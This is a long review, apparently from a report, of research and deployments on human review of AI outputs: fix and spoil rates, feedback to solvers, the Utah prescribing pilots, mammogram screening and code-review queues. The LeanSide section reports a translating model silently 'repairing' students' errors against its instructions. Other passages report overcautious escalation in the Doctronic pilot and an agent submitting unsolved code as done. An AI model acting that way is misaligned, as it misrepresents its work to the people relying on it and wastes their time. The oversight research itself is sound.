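The fix rate c was 31/92, about 34%, and the chance d of spoiling a right answer was 67/644, about 10%. With these values, the threshold formula implies that even if the physicians' time were free, a review would be worthwhile only when the model had more than a 24% chance of being wrong. The model was wrong 12.5% of the time, so sending every case to a physician lowered the accuracy. Sending only the most doubtful cases might have raised it.

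In most of the 67 spoiled answers, the physician saw the right answer but kept their own wrong one. This stubbornness is the opposite of automation bias. In a smaller group of 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and the model had a wrong one. Physicians deferred in 17 of these, giving up their right answer.

When physicians thought that none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations, and physicians who were already half convinced by the wrong answer may have judged its citations more favourably, so the citations may have caused less of the difference than it seems. The result still suggests a risk with automated checks, because a reviewer who sees a simulation that matches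 a wrong solution may treat the match as similar support.

Unlike many reviewers, these physicians answered before they saw the model's answer, and the model (Llama 4 Scout) is not strong by current standards. The two rates should not be applied to circuit problems, where a reviewer can often test an answer by substitution. But they show that qualified people can have a low fix rate and a high spoil rate at the same time.

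Pathologists did worse with the advice they received. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make such switches more frequent, but the estimates were further off. An overworked teaching assistant may likewise accept bad answers no more often than a rested one, but make larger errors when accepting them.

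### Does it help to say that a case was flagged?

A reviewer who knows that a case failed an automated check has reason to be suspicious. Learning-to-defer systems are usually designed on the assumption that people who are told this will decide as they would have alone.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with wildlife photographs. People decided whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 because it was unsure. People learned only that the AI had deferred for a quarter of the photographs, saw only its prediction for another quarter, got both for another, and got neither for the rest.

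The message about deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while seeing the AI's prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. The drop is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them, which made its prediction worthless as evidence. Flagged cases resemble these photographs more than ordinary cases do, since the solver in the circuit trial was wrong on most of the flagged problems. If the two effects add, a reviewer who receives both the flag and the solver's answer does about as well as one who receives neither. It would be best to tell reviewers that a case was flagged but hide the answer until they have formed a view. That takes more time, and it is impossible when the review consists of editing the solver's description or reasoning.

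Telling reviewers that the AI is deferring to them does not always help. Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians a version of the AI that withheld its wrong scores (and a few right ones) and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. Accuracy partly recovered from the 50% that clinicians reached with wrong advice, but the clinicians missed more conditions that needed treatment than they had with no AI. Each of them had confirmed in advance that the message could appear whether or not the AI's score indicated the condition. Perhaps some clinicians took the absence of a warning as mild reassurance. The increase in missed conditions was largest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

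Unlike a deferral, a flag in a circuit pipeline means that two answers disagree. None of these experiments tested that message, but its effect probably depends on the wording. If the flag is a false alarm, a reviewer who is told "the solution is wrong" may replace a correct answer. "The solution and the simulation disagree" is more accurate and leaves open whether the solution is wrong.

Another option is to teach reviewers where a solver tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that this teaching made people better at anticipating errors but did not improve the joint accuracy of person and model. A reviewer who knows that a solver often reverses currents knows where to look, but must still work out the correct direction in the problem at hand.

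### Person and model against the better of the two

The dermatologists who did worse with the model than it would have done alone fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). For 171 of the results, the researchers also knew how the AI did alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

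In a similar 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, the same researchers estimated that loss at 0.23. The intervals overlap, so the newer, larger figure does not show that the loss has grown. But the loss persists even with stronger models.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three trials with doctors, which fit the pattern. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 alone did well. In the two later trials, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone.

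The average result doesn't show that reviewers are a waste of time on escalated cases. Most of these experiments gave people AI help on every case, including the many that the AI would have got right, where people could spoil a correct answer. Escalation sends people only selected cases, in which the solver is unusually likely to be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, as they do in escalation. They call this finding exploratory because the studies with divided work may differ in other respects.

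Relative ability seems to matter most. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews the 2024 analysis, reports that human-AI combinations beat both partners on average when the person was stronger, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. For an instructor, the relevant comparison is accuracy on the flagged cases alone. A solver that is right on 98% of a problem set may be right on only a quarter of the flagged problems, and an instructor who is right on 80% of those is the stronger partner.

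The 2026 results vary so widely that their average predicts little about any one application, and they mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent audited a larger sample.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Theoretical physicists recently found that their answer key, which would seem to give a reviewer an advantage over all the people described above, was less reliable than they had thought. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them.

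Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers counted several more of its answers as errors when they did not match the experts' solutions. After checking more closely and consulting the experts, the researchers found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case. A reviewer who trusted the original solutions would have replaced several correct answers with wrong ones and recorded each as a successful repair.

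The paper does not give the number of these cases. The key may also contain more mistakes than were found, since an answer from Astra that matched an expert's error would have been marked correct and not rechecked.

This will happen more often as solvers improve. Suppose that the expert's own solution is wrong 6% of the time and the solver's 20% of the time, independently. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the expert in about one case in five. If the solver's error rate falls to 2%, it is the expert in about three cases in four. Following the expert in every disagreement is then a bad rule, even though the expert has not got any worse. In the circuit trial, the textbook's answers were taken as correct throughout, which was reasonable for a well-used textbook and a solver that missed a fifth of the problems.

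The "competent human assistant" in the claim by Chen and colleagues has a harder job with each new solver. In 2023, a good student could find most of GPT-4's errors by reading carefully. With o1, the reviewer needed to recognise that a plausible design was not the best one. With a solver like Astra, being able to solve the problem unaided is no longer enough, because the reviewer's own answer may still be less reliable than the solution under review.

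Such a reviewer needs a test that depends on neither solution. For the three phasor currents in P 10.6-4, the reviewer can put both sets of currents back into the equations, which takes a few minutes. For o1's design, it is enough to try one other pair of components. If the worst case drops from 48 units to 40, the claim that nobody can do better is false, even if the reviewer hasn't yet found the best design. Many research calculations have no such quick test. The physicists had to compare the two solutions closely and go back to the people who had written the originals, which is a lot of work when the model's answer ends up unchanged.

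## Experiments on models: does the solver use the correction?

A reviewer can find the error and describe it accurately, and the solver can still return a wrong answer. In the circuit trial, some of the five problems solved after human help might also have been solved by a retry without it. Experiments on models can separate the effect of the correction from the effect of retrying, because the researchers control what the solver receives.

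### Ten rounds of hints from a model with the answer key

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solvers close to ideal help in *Feedback Friction*. After each wrong answer, a feedback model wrote guidance with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. If the guidance contained the final answer, a filter blanked it out. The solver then tried again with the guidance and all its earlier attempts in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

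The experiment compared three types of feedback. Binary feedback was the sentence "The answer is wrong!" For self-generated feedback, the solver received the answer key and explained which step had failed. For strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation. Better explanations helped a lot. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% with strong-model feedback and about 47% with binary feedback.

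Even so, all five solvers (three Llama models, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking) levelled off, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. An ideal solver that acted on all the feedback it received would reach what the researchers call the target accuracy. The best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below this target on AIME, or roughly five to seven problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

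GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected answer would be right by the fourth try. When told only whether its answer was correct, Maverick still had about 14% of the questions wrong after ten rounds. It must have kept repeating answers that had already been rejected.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the persistent errors by reading the full record of each problem that Claude never solved on four of the test sets. It labelled an error "feedback resistance" if the feedback was clear and correct but the solver did not carry it out, and "feedback quality" if the feedback was wrong, vague or beside the point. Ambiguous questions and formatting problems went into a third group. Two people labelled a sample of 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. Feedback resistance accounted for 63% to 100% of the persistent errors, depending on the model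 and the test set.

Some of those shares rest on very few problems. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on GPQA, the split is 85.7% to 14.3%, which seven problems split six to one would give. "Resistance" also covers both a solver that may disregard a comment and one that may be unable to apply it. In a task that applied base-16 rules to five-digit multiplication, no solver got above 20%, which looks more like inability.

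The researchers found no clear link between these failures and the solver's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of steps. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped, but some failures remained. Different models got stuck on different questions, so another model might solve a question that the first could not, and trying this before a person writes the answer would take little effort.

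### Newer models

The plateau has almost disappeared in the best recent models when they get exact feedback on simple tasks. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks that a program can check completely, such as writing a text of an exact length that must keep certain phrases. The program listed every remaining fault after each draft, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 99.8% of the tasks right and Claude Opus 5 with 99.0%. Qwen3.7 Plus reached 69% overall and only 43% on the exact-length tasks.

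These scores include first drafts that needed no revision. But when small models revised identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B still beat three others by 42 to 77 points, so skill at revising is partly separate from skill at writing.

A message such as "delete nine words" already contains the repair. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that leave more room for misunderstanding, including code and instructions with many requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 842 revisions by recent models and classed 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to advise on side businesses and decline off-topic questions. It answered an off-topic question, and the feedback pointed this out. In each revision, it answered the question again but recommended a different business.

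Some revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. A reviewer therefore has to recheck the whole solution, including the parts that were right before.

Yen and colleagues also ran the comparison that the circuit trial lacked. On tasks that need specialist knowledge, they counted how many of the first attempt's missed requirements the best later attempt met.

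| What the solver received | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent new attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Comments from a critic without the criteria helped no more than another attempt, which is discouraging for a teaching assistant who has no answer key. A critic with the criteria can nearly dictate the answer, so 73.8% is nearer to a best case. Even with that critic's comments, the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.7, fully completed only half of the tasks within five attempts, compared with at most 14% for any model making independent attempts.

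On code, however, the bare verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts, presumably because the model could work out for itself why a program had failed. The verdict made almost no difference to two other models.

The effect that *Feedback Friction* describes remains in newer models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the task. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-5 gained more from a teacher's comments than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though both gains were limited. In code repair, *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that reasoning models kept improving over several rounds, while models without explicit reasoning often stopped improving after one or two.

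Stronger models also need the comment less. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model revising real responses resolved 70% of the users' complaints without seeing them and 89% after seeing them. A small model resolved 26% without seeing them and 53% after.

### Telling a solver that a right answer is wrong

A comment can do harm when the flagged solution was already right. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chemistry model was told that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

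The theory's example of a better solver had 67 flagged cases, of which 18 were wrong and 49 right. If a reviewer told a model like this one "your answer is wrong" in every flagged case, the model would correct about one wrong answer and lose 11 to 16 right ones.

General-purpose models may cope better. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and o4-mini improved on mathematics even when every reply they received was "incorrect", helped by a selective majority vote over their attempts. It is still safer to tell the solver that the solution and the simulation disagree, without saying which is wrong.

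### Partnership with a simulated person

HAS-Bench, by Wu and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of different kinds of human help, but it uses GPT-4.1 to simulate the person. It covers 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. The AI agents are also older models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the tasks withhold a fact that only the simulated person has, so part of any gain comes from new information rather than from correction.

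Working with the simulated person as an equal partner raised the models' success rate by an average of 8.4 points over working alone. Together they solved 28.1% of the tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed alone, but only 0.5% of those that Llama had failed. Llama did get help on the coding tasks, where the simulated person took 41% of the steps, but its success rate there stayed at 1.7%.

The 28.1% is an average over six domains. By number of tasks, the published rates work out to 73 rescues among 307 failures. They also imply that 22 of the 90 tasks GPT-4.1 had solved alone came out wrong with the partner, a loss the rescue rate does not count. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each setting ran only once.

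Having the simulated person take more initiative had mixed effects. In a further test with GPT-4.1 on coding and research, the simulated person volunteered a fixed set of information at a fixed moment. This rescued 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership, but caused 13 that had succeeded to fail. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to input that was too early, redundant or distracting. Almost all of the net gain was in coding, where 19 tasks were rescued and 6 newly failed, compared with 8 and 7 in research.

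The best kind of help depended on the task. When a requirement was hidden, answering the agent's questions before it committed itself rescued 29% of the failures, while commenting on its output rescued 17%. When the work needed repeated checking, answering questions rescued 14% and commenting rescued 31%. In five of the six task types, allowing every kind of help at once did worse than the best single kind, though some of these groups are small.

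### Commenting on a step or editing it

When a reviewer comments on a wrong step, the step stays in the conversation, which can make the solver repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six small models became more likely to write a failed command again once the command and its error message were in the transcript. The model's most likely next output was an exact copy of the failed command in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command's text in the transcript, whatever the error message said.

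In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the faulty text instead. The reviewer edits the solver's written reasoning like a document. The system then highlights the edit, trims the text before it, deletes most of what follows and masks numbers outside the edited passage. Another model condenses the result, and the solver starts again from the question and this corrected outline.

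In a test of the method on 20,000 hard problems in mathematics and science, the solver got 54% right at first. We can calculate from the published pass rates how likely each round of correction was to fix a problem that was still unsolved.

| Round | Comment in the conversation | Edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 45% |
| 2 | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 21% | 11% |
| 4 | 8% | 28% |

Over four rounds, comments fixed 57% of the initial failures and edits fixed 71%. In an "expert" version, where the reviewer could also do part of the calculation by hand, edits fixed 62% after one round and 83% after four.

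The edited version started afresh while the comments piled up in a long conversation, so the comparison also includes the effect of a fresh start. That effect alone probably doesn't explain the gap. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues cleared the history of two small models that were repeating themselves, the models wrote something new far more often, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 percentage points.

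In *Deep Interaction*, a program with access to the reference solutions made most of the corrections. As a check, students corrected 200 problems that the solver had failed. They succeeded on 172 within four rounds, while the program succeeded on 150. The program's running totals over the four rounds were exactly 0, 50, 100 and 150, which suggests that the researchers chose the problems by the round in which the program solved them. If so, other reviewers should not expect the same success rate as the students.

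Neither method worked well when the solver had misread an image. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the solver may follow a wrong edit, which matters because reviewers make mistakes. Reviewers can edit only the reasoning that the system displays.

### Programmers describing bugs

*ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of competitive programming, used feedback from real people in one part. Five computer science graduate students helped GPT-4 Turbo with 300 problems after a round of automatic debugging. They could describe bugs but not edit the code, and they had up to ten rounds for each problem.

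The share of programs that passed every test rose from 38% to 62%, which means that about 39% of the failing programs were fixed. The fix rate was about 70% on easy problems, 48% on medium ones and 23% on hard ones. GPT-4 Turbo did much better on single bugs, fixing 87% of those that a student described accurately. But the students found only 71% of the bugs, and one remaining bug is enough to make a program fail. In total, the number of bugs fell by half, from 249 to 124.

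Comments fixed some kinds of bug much more often than others. Calculation errors fell from 25 to 4, and errors in the logical direction of the solution fell from 33 to 12. Errors in control flow, such as loops and branches, fell only from 46 to 30, and cases of suboptimal code from 20 to 19. Yang and colleagues suggest that a person may have to change the code directly for the last two kinds.

They also simulated programmers who commented at earlier stages. Advice on writing the code helped most. Clarifying the problem statement helped least, because the models already summarised the requirements with at least 90% accuracy. Circuit solvers that misread wiring should gain more from a corrected input.

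### Corrections that the software makes unasked

Software that translates a person's words for a checker can change their meaning. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean, step by step, and then back into English so the students can compare the result with the original. Experts examined 137 proofs from sessions with 23 students. The tool misrepresented 18 of the 1,038 correct steps but 22 of the 117 wrong ones.

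Twelve cases occurred because the translating model repaired the student's mistake. For example, if a student left out a transpose, the matrix dimensions no longer matched and the Lean statement did not compile. The model then rewrote the statement until it compiled, although it had been told to preserve mistakes. Lean could then certify a step that the student had never written.

In 11 rounds of revision, students noticed that the English version differed from their own and so discovered their mistake. In three other cases, they did not notice that the tool had changed their claim, and each time the next revision was unproductive. A green mark beside a step made students less likely to read it closely.

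The circuit pipeline has a similar loop, in which Gemini corrects the syntax of the simulator file. If a reviewer corrects the description of a figure but forgets to say where one end of a resistor goes, Gemini might add a connection so that the file runs. The simulator would then test a circuit that nobody described. Showing the reviewer the simulated circuit would reveal the added connection.

### Choosing a repair, or writing the answer

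Together, these experiments support a rough match between errors and repairs. The evidence is strongest for single wrong steps, and in several places it relies on simulated help.

| Error | Repair to try |
|---|---|
| Misread figure or missing fact | Correct the written input and solve afresh, without the old derivation |
| One wrong step in a sound method | Edit the step and delete what follows |
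| Several missed requirements | Name each one in a comment, then recheck everything |
| Long calculation that goes wrong | Supply the result, or have software compute it |
| Poor overall design or tangled control flow | Write or rewrite that part by hand |

For a misread figure, correcting the description is safer than asking the solver for a second look at the same image.

A reviewer can decide whether to try another correction by comparing its expected time with the time needed to write the answer by hand. Suppose writing the answer takes M minutes, one more correction and a check of the result take m minutes, and the correction works with probability g. If the reviewer writes the answer after a failed correction, trying once more takes m + (1 − g)M minutes on average. This is less than M only when g > m/M.

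If a correction takes three minutes and writing the answer takes fifteen, g must exceed 20% for the correction to save time. At the rates in *Deep Interaction*, a first edit saves nearly four minutes on average, and a first comment saves just over half a minute. For a second edit, g is only 17%, so on average it takes more time than it saves.

A repeated answer is a reason to stop sooner. Among tasks still unsolved after four revisions, Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that the odds of later success were about a twentieth as high for a model that had only repeated itself as for one that had never repeated itself. This is a correlation, but that is enough for a reviewer who only needs to predict whether the model will succeed if they continue.

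The reviewer should also stop prompting if they have already solved the problem while finding the error. M is then only the time needed to write down the result. For the three currents in P 10.6-4, pasting in the result from software takes less time than writing a comment, even one that is certain to work.

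## Deployed systems and surveys: how much review is done and what it catches

Organisations that use AI for daily work must decide how many of its outputs a person should check, usually without having the correct answers to compare them with. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed teams running AI agents about how they check the results. Of those who answered, 74% rely on people, 52% use a second model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules. Many combine methods.

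The 74% represents 23 of the 31 teams that answered this question. The researchers received 306 responses, of which 86 described a system in production or in a pilot, and every question was optional. Even if the 31 teams were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 55% to 88%. They were not, since the researchers recruited through Berkeley events, online groups and their own professional networks. The researchers advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The answers also date from 2025, when the agents ran on much weaker models.

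The figure is a count of systems, so it doesn't measure what share of outputs people review or how many errors they find. It may also combine different kinds of work, since in the researchers' interviews with 20 teams, some experts validated answers during development and others approved the agent's suggestions in daily use.

The interviews are more informative about how outputs are routed to reviewers. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used people. The judge rates its confidence in each output, and experts review the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Neither of the Georgia Tech systems took such a sample. Sampling matters most where the consequences of an unnoticed error are slow to appear. For example, one team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes are discovered only through financial losses or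 delays for patients.

Many teams also limit how many steps an agent can take alone. Among 60 deployed agents, 68% take fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Some interviewed teams said that an agent that takes minutes to respond is still ten times as fast as a person, but that comparison leaves out the time an expert then spends on approval.

### A quarter of the exam answers in Texas

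Texas used the same combination of doubtful cases and a random sample on a much larger scale. In 2024, a computer began scoring most of the written answers in the state's school exams, and the Texas Education Agency planned to send about a quarter of them to human scorers. These included answers the program scored with low confidence, unusual answers such as those with slang, and a random sample. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before.

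Only the random sample can show whether the other three quarters have the right scores, because the program selected the doubtful answers for being unusually hard to score.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a system in which the share of reviewed cases falls as evidence accumulates. Nolla Health launched the pilot in October 2026, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes it as the first AI pilot of its kind. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their medical history, and the app can then prescribe a cream or another topical treatment. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor.

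ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's schedule for the rest.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

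The number of reviews therefore starts at two per prescription, drops to one, and ends at little more than one for every ten prescriptions. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third could not begin before the end of December 2026. No results appear to be public yet. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's permission lasts twelve months and is explicitly not an endorsement. The agreement also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

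To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These targets are less strict than they look. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6%. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, so a system could often choose the wrong cream and still meet the target for adverse events.

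Another weakness of the agreement target is that both physicians see the AI's prescription before judging it. They work independently of each other, but the experiments on doctors show that a suggestion can strongly influence them. The state would learn more from the same number of reviews if one of the two wrote a prescription before seeing the AI's.

### What physicians made of the renewals

Results are available from an earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs since January 2026. In the first phase, a physician reviews every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), which followed the medical licensing board's request that the state suspend the pilot.

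Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages for the first five months. The table shows them as cases per 100 requests.

| Per 100 requests | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal (72)** | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information) |
| **AI escalated the case (28)** | 19.3 | 8.7 (escalation too cautious) |

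If the physicians were right, about 26 of the 100 requests needed a person, and the AI escalated 19 of them, or 75%. The 6.5 renewals in the upper right corner are the possible silent errors. A physician saw them in this phase, but a system that sent people only the escalated cases would have sent these renewals straight to the pharmacy.

A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI. At least one of the two physicians was satisfied with 97% of the recommended renewals. By that standard, only about two disputed renewals per 100 requests remain, and the proportion of cases needing a person that the AI correctly escalated rises to 90%. However, the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could overturn the first physician's objections but could not find errors the first had missed. Rechecking some of the 65.5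 undisputed renewals per 100 requests would make the comparison fairer.

Physicians also disagree with each other, which limits how high any agreement rate can go. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disagreements mostly involved mild risks. The state removed one drug from the programme and started an independent evaluation, which is needed because the reviewers so far were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small.

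Before the launch, Doctronic's data showed that its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the pilot, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals and about 85% of all the AI's decisions. The company may have defined a match differently before the launch, but a gap this large is a good reason to keep reviewing live cases.

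Doctronic's co-founder has said the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it stopped escalating only the 8.7 cases per 100 where physicians thought escalation was too cautious, the escalated share would fall from 28% to 19%. In practice, a looser rule would probably also let through some cases that did need a physician. The state is in no hurry to make the change, and its AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

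The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists reducing clinicians' workload as one of its aims. Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first phase, and a physician was reviewing every request. The AI may still have saved time by gathering the patient's information, but neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports review times.

Accounts of the planned reduction also differ. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in the second phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Axios reports that the figure of 250 applies separately to each group of drugs, which could mean many more reviews before the first phase ends.

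Even a long and careful record of this kind can't show whether patients are better off or whether the arrangement causes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. The agreement rate measures only how often one physician accepts the AI's decision, and the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renewed their prescriptions in the ordinary way. Without the AI, a doctor at the end of a busy clinic might also have renewed some of the 6.5 disputed prescriptions without asking for another blood test, and some patients might have gone without their drugs while waiting for an appointment.

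### Mammograms and the second reader

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. In the AI group, only mammograms that scored 10 went to a second radiologist.

| | AI decides on second reader | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
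| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With the AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers in a group of almost the same size. The last row comes closest to a count of silent errors, since it includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. These were diagnosed later in the ordinary course of care, so nobody had to guess which unflagged mammograms to recheck. The difference in that row could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more, but the result still met the trial's standard for being no worse than two readers.

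The trial did not isolate the effect of routing. Radiologists in the AI group could also see the risk scores, and on the riskier mammograms the AI marked suspicious areas. This help may explain most of the extra cancers detected, while the reduction in workload came from dropping the second reader. The workload figure counts readings rather than hours, and a mammogram with several marks may take longer to read.

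For an instructor with a set of circuit solutions, the result supports one part of the escalation theory, that a machine's risk estimates can focus human attention on fewer cases without a detectable loss of quality. But it is not evidence that a person can repair what the machine wrote. The radiologist looks at the original image and decides whether to call the woman back, much as an instructor might solve a problem from the textbook figure. The radiologist does not correct a faulty derivation or write comments for a solver to use in another attempt.

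### The queue for AI-written code

Code review is closer to correcting a written solution, because the reviewer reads what the model wrote and can send it back. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) points out that reviewers at large organisations were already short of time before agents began proposing changes. Agents can give them a lot of poor work to review. In one set of tests that Jarmak reports, a model submitted a solution in every run but solved the problem in only 44% of them. At that rate, if every submission went straight to a reviewer, more than half of the reviews would be of code that did not solve the problem.

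In 2025, Faros AI, a company that sells software-engineering analytics, compared teams with high and low use of AI. The high-use teams merged 98% more changes, and their review times were 91% longer. The review time probably includes waiting, so the increase suggests a backlog more than extra effort per change. The comparison wasn't randomised, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, such as working on newer products.

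The research group METR measured review effort in a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. When AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and the tasks took 19% longer than when it was forbidden. They also spent time prompting and waiting, among other things, so only the comparison with the AI-free tasks showed the total effect. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown may no longer apply.

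Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many changes they receive, not just the percentage sent to them. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 50 changes a day and 20% of changes go to review. If agents produce 200 changes a day, the reviewers receive 40 and can keep up. If agents produce 400, the reviewers receive 80 and the queue grows by 30 every day. They must then work faster or let some changes through unread, and both are likely to lower the fix rate.

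A completed review may also have no effect. Jarmak distinguishes a gate, which can stop a change, from an advisory review, in which a person can record a rejection but the software can still proceed. A company that counts both as "human review" will overstate how much protection its reviewers provide.

### Checking that nobody records

AI users do much of the checking themselves without escalating it, so it never enters a company's records and would not count toward a system's review load. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate student workers at a large American research university. Thirty-one said they verify the model's output with other sources, 12 compare the answers of several models, and 32 rephrase their requests repeatedly to get a usable result.

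One student spent two hours unsuccessfully prompting a model for help with a data problem in the programming language R, then learned the operation from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. The rule for choosing between another correction and writing the answer by hand implies that this student should have stopped prompting much earlier, but the rule assumes that the reviewer can estimate in advance how long each option will take. The same student later noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The student had accepted a function, written by the model, that generated the expected result.

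Twenty-two of the students had stopped using the model for at least one kind of task because it caused too much trouble. One stopped using it to find research papers because it kept inventing them, and checking would take "as much time or more" than an ordinary search. When people drop the tasks that take longest to check, the average review time falls and the success rate rises among the remaining uses, even if the model has not changed. A survey of deployed systems has a similar bias, because it leaves out projects that companies abandoned because checking was too expensive.

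Viana and colleagues did not time any of this work, and a sample of 36 volunteers from one university is not enough to estimate how common it is elsewhere. The interviews are mainly useful for deciding what a time study should include, such as failed prompts and searches for sources as well as the final review.

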